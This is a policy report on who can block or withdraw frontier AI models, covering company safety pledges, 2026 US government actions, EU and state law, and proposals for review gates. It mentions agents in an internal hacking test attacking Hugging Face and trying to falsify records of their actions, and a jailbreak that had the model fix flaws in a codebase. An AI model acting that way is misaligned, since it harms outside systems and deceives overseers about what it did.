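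Penalties have to make hiding an incident more expensive than reporting it. Suppose reporting an incident leads to restrictions that cost the developer 2 million dollars, and a hidden incident has a 1 in 10 chance of being discovered. Hiding it is cheaper on average unless discovery costs the developer more than 20 million dollars. Heavy penalties for the incident itself strengthen the motive to hide it, because they make reporting more expensive. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) generally responds to a poor performance indicator with meetings, extra inspections and, if performance keeps declining, stronger orders. It mostly keeps fines for conduct such as wilfully misreporting information or discriminating against workers who raise safety concerns.

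## Who can enforce a gate or withdraw a model?

When a model fails its gate, or its risk score passes an action level, someone needs the authority to hold it back even though doing so costs its developer money. That may be an executive or a committee of directors at the company, or a regulator, a minister or a court.

### Companies that bind themselves

OpenAI's internal safety group can only make recommendations, but a committee of its board can stop a launch. In October 2025, the attorneys general of California and Delaware made that power a condition of allowing OpenAI to restructure. The committee can halt a release even if the model is within the company's risk thresholds. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a designated safety officer usually decide whether to release a model, and the company loses revenue when they block one.

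A company can also rewrite its rules. Anthropic's first safety policy, from 2023, committed it to pause training if its models' abilities advanced faster than its safety measures. In February 2026 it dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. Anthropic argued that if a careful developer stopped alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would no longer be able to do safety research on the best models. It also thought a single company could not achieve some of the protections, such as security against the most capable state hackers.

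The first argument is reasonable if a rival already offers an equally dangerous model, because holding back a second one prevents little harm. But any company with competitors can use the same argument against almost any pause. A commitment to pause matters only when the company has a lot to lose by keeping it, and that is also when arguments for dropping it sound most convincing.

Critics took the change as a reason not to rely on such promises. In November the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, organised a public statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company", and the organisers cited the February decision. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) argues in *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, its blueprint for federal law, that self-regulation is fundamentally unstable because developers can revise their commitments at will. Karpf (2026), in *Who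 Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that commercial incentives can cause a race to the bottom, but objected that Anthropic was winning that race while preparing to sell shares to the public.

Anthropic has still shown restraint since February, pausing general releases of new frontier models and delaying its next training run in November. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, noted that its shares were up about 8% in early trading after it announced the delay, so investors didn't obviously mind. Amodei writes that the company has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that it sometimes does the right thing when that requires a sacrifice and sometimes doesn't. Outsiders can't base plans on this restraint, because the company may end it whenever it likes.

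### What the US government did in 2026

Anthropic's April announcement of Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusual hacking ability, prompted the American government to act. The table lists what the public learned over the following months about the government's criteria and evidence.

| Date | Step | Criteria made public | Evidence made public |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 June | Order creating a voluntary review | The procedure, but not the classified threshold | None, as it concerned no particular model |
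| 12 June | Withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | None | Anthropic's account of a jailbreak |
| 26 June | Limited preview of GPT-5.6 | None for choosing customers | OpenAI's own safety tests |
| 30 June | End of the controls on Fable 5 | None | A test result for a new filter |
| 7 July | Clearance of GPT-5.6 | None | News of further government tests, without results |
| Early August | Framework for the most capable models | None | None |
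| 29 September | Accord with six companies | Four layers of controls | None |

#### The voluntary review

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. Under the order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using a classified test of hacking ability. The developer of such a model can give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with other trusted partners, and can work with the government to choose those partners. Under a separate clause, nothing in this part of the order authorises a mandatory licence or preclearance.

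The NSA's threshold only determines which models are eligible for review. The order sets no standard that a model must meet before release and gives nobody the power to block a release, so the review is advisory. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that the review could miss dangers if major developers declined to take part, if the definition of a covered model was too narrow, or if the review was too short.

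#### The withdrawal of Fable 5

Ten days later the government used a compulsory power. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company received an export-control directive on 12 June to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States and those on its own staff. Bloomberg reported in *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) that a US official confirmed the directive came from the Commerce Department.

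Governments normally use export controls to keep weapons and sensitive technology from going abroad, but American rules can also cover access by foreigners inside the country. To be sure of complying with the directive, Anthropic disabled Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 for every customer. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's guide, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, calls the directive an escalation and advises AI companies to consider whether they need to check users' nationality.

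The letter gave no details of the security concern. From what officials said, Anthropic understood that someone had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards by asking it to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws. Anthropic reviewed a demonstration, which turned up a few minor flaws that were already known. The company said other public models could find them without a jailbreak. Techopedia reports that those models included GPT-5.5 and the Chinese company Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, neither of which the directive covered.

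*Check Before Launch* (Sexton, 2026), a memo for the think tank Third Way, adds that another company had found the jailbreak and alerted officials who had taken no part in Fable 5's earlier safety evaluations. If Anthropic's account is right, the withdrawal removed little danger. The government may have had evidence it didn't share, but outsiders can't check.

Commerce lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day, 19 days after the directive. Bove (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick confirmed the change on social media. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* attributes the decision to security commitments that Anthropic had made.

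Anthropic had also retrained a filter. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing body, found that it blocked the disputed technique in more than 99% of attempts, according to Techopedia. Anthropic acknowledged that the new filter also flagged more harmless coding requests. Sexton complains that the administration never explained why it lifted the controls, so other developers can't tell whether a weaker filter would have been enough.

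#### The limited launch of GPT-5.6

OpenAI was about to launch GPT-5.6 while Fable 5 was still offline. Lutnick reportedly called OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to warn against a public release without prior approval. OpenAI released the model only as a preview on 26 June, and the government had to clear each customer first, according to Roytburg and Nolan's *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that around 20 companies were approved. It was unclear what a customer had to do to qualify, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns*.

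OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) reports that the company used more than 700,000 GPU-hours to search automatically for jailbreaks that work across many requests. In tests on two browsers, GPT-5.6 Sol found flaws and some building blocks of an attack, but didn't produce a complete working attack by itself. OpenAI therefore rated it below its Critical level. The company accepted the preview as a short-term step but objected to making government approval of customers the long-term default, arguing that this keeps good tools from defenders as well as everyone else.

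CAISI then ran more tests, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wins US clearance for a broad GPT-5.6 rollout*. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the government approved a broad launch on 7 July, and OpenAI set it for 9 July.

The government's approval concerned public release, but the harm occurred in internal testing. On 8 July, between the approval and the launch, OpenAI began the internal hacking test in which GPT-5.6 Sol and other models went on to attack Hugging Face.

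#### The unpublished framework and the accord

The executive order also called for a framework for covered models within 60 days. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* reports that the administration finished the framework in early August but declined to publish it. The think tank calls it voluntary "in name only", because every developer had seen what happened to Anthropic. The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions* which models it covers, who may read it, and whether it prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The last question matters for Britain's AI Security Institute, which relies on voluntary access to American models.

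On 29 September Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker NVIDIA. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control:

1. Staff monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, and make sure that it doesn't hack into systems.
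2. A separate internal team checks that this monitoring works and that someone fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and makes sure that the company fixes the problems.

The accord gives auditors a place in every signatory's procedures, which is new. But it creates no legal duty, and none of these layers explicitly lets anyone stop a release. Trump called the accord morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. Basu (2026) summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

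### What the law requires now

The European Union has an explicit legal power to withdraw a general-purpose model. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for such models. It can demand documents, test a model itself, and request that the provider reduce a risk, restrict the model, or withdraw or recall it from the EU market. A provider that doesn't comply risks a fine of up to 3% of its annual worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. It can challenge the fine before the EU's Court of Justice. Amendments that the Commission proposed in November 2025 would have delayed rules for high-risk uses, such as software that screens job applicants, but did not change the August 2026 date for these powers.

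The Act provides a power to withdraw a model but not a gate, because a developer doesn't need the Commission's permission before a release. The Commission needs time to gather evidence, and developers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

Three American states have laws on frontier models: California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* describes all three as transparency legislation, which Anthropic supported. ARI notes that such laws make developers publish safety frameworks but don't guarantee that the frameworks are adequate. New York's legislature first passed a ban on deploying a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but later amendments removed it.

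| Law | Can the authority stop a release? | Deadline for reporting a serious incident |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Yes, by restriction, withdrawal or recall | 2 to 15 days under the Code of Practice, depending on the harm |
| California's SB 53 | No | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger of death or serious injury |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | No | 72 hours |

The reporting deadlines start when a developer learns of an incident. OpenAI discovered some of its agents' misbehaviour only months afterwards, so even a 24-hour deadline would have left the authorities uninformed until then. Reporting also depends on the definition of an incident, which in California covers a loss of control that causes death or injury, and a model that deceives its developer to get round controls in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. Nobody was hurt in the attack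 on Hugging Face, but some agents tried to falsify records of their actions, so lawyers could argue for or against treating it as an incident under California's definition.

#### When breaking a promise becomes illegal

SB 53 also lets California's attorney general seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation from a large developer that doesn't follow its own published framework. If Model A's developer promised to withhold any model whose safeguards stop fewer than 98% of trial attacks, then released one that stops 95%, the state would have to prove only that the developer broke its promise, not that a 95% rate is dangerous.

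The penalty is small, however. If a month's delay would cost the developer 10 million dollars, paying 1 million for a single violation is cheaper than waiting. The EU's maximum, 3% of yearly turnover, would be harder to treat as a business expense. For a developer with a turnover of 20 billion dollars, it would be 600 million.

The developer can also avoid a penalty by changing its framework before breaking it. California only requires it to publish a material change, with a justification, within 30 days. Outsiders would have had more reason to complain if Anthropic had made its February revision in secret, but even then the law wouldn't have required the company to keep its old commitments.

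#### Lawsuits after harm

On 16 November, four months after the attack on Hugging Face, California sued OpenAI over it, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. A court may eventually order a remedy, but it would come too late to prevent the break-in.

The prospect of a lawsuit can still affect an earlier decision. In the example used to set pass marks, a false pass costs society 99 times as much as a false block, $B$. A developer that expects to pay only a tenth of the damage releases a model unless the chance that it is unsafe exceeds 9.2%. If liability raises the developer's share to half, that limit falls to

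$$\frac{B}{B + 49.5B} \approx 2\%$$

This is much closer to the 1% that would be best for everyone. But the effect depends on whether victims can trace the harm to the model and whether the developer can pay. No company could compensate the victims of a large enough catastrophe. Amodei wants to keep existing liability alongside regulation, and argues that compliance with an AI law shouldn't protect a company that fails to take reasonable care. Mowshowitz agrees and adds that liability alone doesn't give companies the right incentives.

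### Proposals for a blocking power

Several proposals would give the US government a clearer power to stop a model.

| Proposal | What could trigger a block | Who decides | Timing and review |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, as introduced | An imminent catastrophic risk | Secretary of Commerce | A private verifier reports the risk within 72 hours |
| ARI | Present or imminent severe harm | Named senior officials, then a court | Immediate effect, but the order lapses after 72 hours unless officials go to court |
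| Third Way | Failure in a mandatory review | CAISI or licensed verifiers | Before public release, with time limits on decisions |
| Amodei | Unacceptable risk in one of four areas | Government, using outside assessments | Protections against arbitrary decisions |
| Center for American Progress | Serious risk from a frontier model | The executive branch | Temporary, with court review and perhaps an override by Congress |

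Three Republicans and three Democrats introduced the FRONTIER Act, which went to two House committees on 23 July (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). Its sponsors updated it in November. As introduced, it would impose heavier duties on larger developers, including audits and incident reports (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a model's development as well as its release. But Sexton points out that the bill never requires anyone to decide, before a model reaches the public, whether to block it. The Secretary's power would therefore be an emergency measure rather than a routine gate.

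Third Way's plan would create the gate by requiring every frontier model to pass a review before public release, with infrastructure defenders getting access first. Its weakness is its focus on the public launch, although oversight would also run during development. ARI's plan explicitly covers a company's internal use of its models, and would require each developer's safety framework to include conditions for stopping development. If the developer and the regulator disagreed about whether a safeguard was adequate, work would stop until they agreed. Like the rule for banks in the yellow zone, this puts the burden on the company.

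Amodei's plan would let the government block or reverse a model's release, but only over four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could accelerate the other three. Outside testers would first assess models above a set amount of training compute for these risks. Amodei compares the plan to aviation safety, where an aircraft must pass technical tests before it carries passengers.

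In the Fable 5 case, ARI's plan would also have let the government act at 5:21 pm on 12 June, but the order would have lapsed 72 hours later unless officials had asked a court to extend it. An extension would have required substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm, and a few known, minor flaws would probably not have been enough. Under the FRONTIER Act, officials would have had to argue that one narrow jailbreak created an imminent catastrophic risk.

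A draft bill from October would limit government intervention to imminent risks of more than 1 billion dollars in damage, or 50 deaths or serious injuries. California uses much the same figures to define a catastrophic risk. A high threshold makes political misuse harder, but the word "imminent" could exclude some of the worst dangers. Suppose a model has a 1 in 100 chance each year of causing an attack that does 50 billion dollars in damage. The expected damage is 500 million dollars a year, yet on any given day nobody could show that an attack was about to happen. Such a risk could be weighed at a routine gate before release, but an emergency power might be usable only once an attack had begun.

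### Who should pay the verifier?

The FRONTIER Act would have the government license private auditors called independent verification organisations. According to BillTrack50, they would continually assess whether the largest developers' frameworks adequately reduce catastrophic risks. Private auditors could hire quickly and might be harder for a president to influence than a government agency.

Sexton objects that the companies being audited would pay their verifiers, so a strict verifier might lose customers to a lenient one. The bill would also shield verifiers from most lawsuits over the harms they assess. PolicyRisk describes a narrow exception for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct, so a careless verifier would face little risk of being sued. According to PolicyRisk, the bill would also exempt assessment reports from freedom-of-information requests, so the public couldn't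 easily find out about the carelessness.

ARI would start with government examiners, because it thinks no healthy market for private verifiers exists yet. Once enough verifiers had qualified, the government and a verifier chosen by the developer would both examine each developer. In a final phase, a second private verifier, assigned by the government, would replace the government's examiners, though the government would still do some of the examinations in every area.

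Trying five verifiers and using the most favourable result is like retesting a model five times, which raised an unsafe model's chance of passing from 5% to 23%. If the model must also pass a test by a verifier that the government assigns, the chance falls to

$$0.23 \times 0.05 \approx 1.2\%$$

This assumes that the two verifiers make mistakes independently. If both use the same public benchmarks, or a model recognises both tests, the second verifier adds much less.

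### Objections to letting governments decide

#### Political abuse

A president could block a critic's model or reward an ally. The Center for American Progress gives the example of a secret decision to let the Republican National Committee, but not the Democrats, use a new model before an election. It also mentions the administration's court fight with Anthropic, which the Defense Department has been trying to label a "supply chain risk". Sexton asks whether officials would have ordered OpenAI to withdraw GPT-5.5 after a similar telephone call.

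Nobody has shown that politics motivated the Fable 5 directive, and the Center for American Progress accepts that it may have been legitimate. But when the standard is secret, outsiders cannot tell a fair decision from an unfair one. This supports a statute with public criteria and a quick appeal, since the government has already restricted models without one. Courts provide less protection if they must rely on classified evidence, so an independent technical body should be able to examine that evidence too.

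#### Delay

Developers release models every few months, but Sexton notes that agencies such as the Food and Drug Administration can take years to decide. The delays in 2026 were shorter. The public waited 13 days for GPT-5.6 after its preview, and Fable 5 was unavailable for 19 days. Even so, every week in a closed preview gave OpenAI's rivals a chance to win its customers.

The value of a delay depends on what the reviewers find in that time. If a month costs 10 million dollars and a false pass costs 990 million, a month's review pays for itself if it lowers the chance of a false pass by just over 1 percentage point. CAISI would struggle to review every model for a month on its present budget of 15 million dollars a year, and Third Way wants Congress to provide at least 100 million. A legal deadline would prevent endless reviews, but Congress would have to decide what happens when the reviewers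 miss it. Letting the model go ahead would reward developers for answering reviewers slowly, while keeping it blocked would in effect ban the model if the agency lacked the money to finish its review.

#### Entrenched incumbents

Compliance has fixed costs, which take up a larger share of a small company's budget. A $5 million audit would add 5% to the expenses of a developer that spends $100 million on training, but 0.05% to those of one that spends $10 billion. Leading companies may therefore support rules that keep out competitors.

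The usual answer is to exempt small developers. ARI's plan applies only to a company that has started or completed a training run of at least $10^{26}$ computing operations and has spent at least 100 million dollars on training in the past year. The exemption protects most newcomers, but a cheap model could become dangerous as training methods improve, so ARI would have the regulator review the computing threshold and eventually replace it with a measure of capability. The arrangement for GPT-5.6 affected competition differently, because about 20 companies got the model before their rivals, who didn't know how to qualify.

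#### Federal and state rules

Companies also object to following fifty sets of rules. The FRONTIER Act would override state laws that impose new duties on developers for risk transparency, audits and incident reports. Under ARI's plan, a developer that met the federal rules would automatically satisfy any state rule that was equivalent or weaker, but states could still demand more. Amodei also wants federal law to mainly set a minimum standard. His approach has the advantage that states can keep enforcing their own rules if a federal agency is slow or under political pressure.

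### Could a risk score have legal force?

No known AI law or proposal attaches a legal consequence to a continuously updated risk score, whereas banking rules raise a bank's capital requirement after its risk model fails. The NSA's classified threshold concerns a model's hacking ability and only makes the model eligible for review. The EU's Code of Practice calls for monitoring after release, but the provider judges what the results mean. The Commission's power to withdraw a model doesn't depend on any particular number.

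ARI's plan comes closer, because each developer's framework would have to state the thresholds in model behaviour or test results at which the developer must respond. Government examiners would check whether the developer kept to those thresholds and whether the thresholds were strict enough.

In California, a developer could give its own score some legal force without a new law. Suppose Model A's developer states in its published framework that it will allow only verified users to access the model when the chance of an excessive incident rate reaches 60%. If the score reaches 67% and the developer does nothing, the attorney general could seek a penalty because the developer broke its own rule. But the law gives developers a reason to avoid such precise commitments, since a vague promise to "take appropriate action" is much harder to break. A regulator would have to require the number and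 check the data behind it before the public could rely on either.
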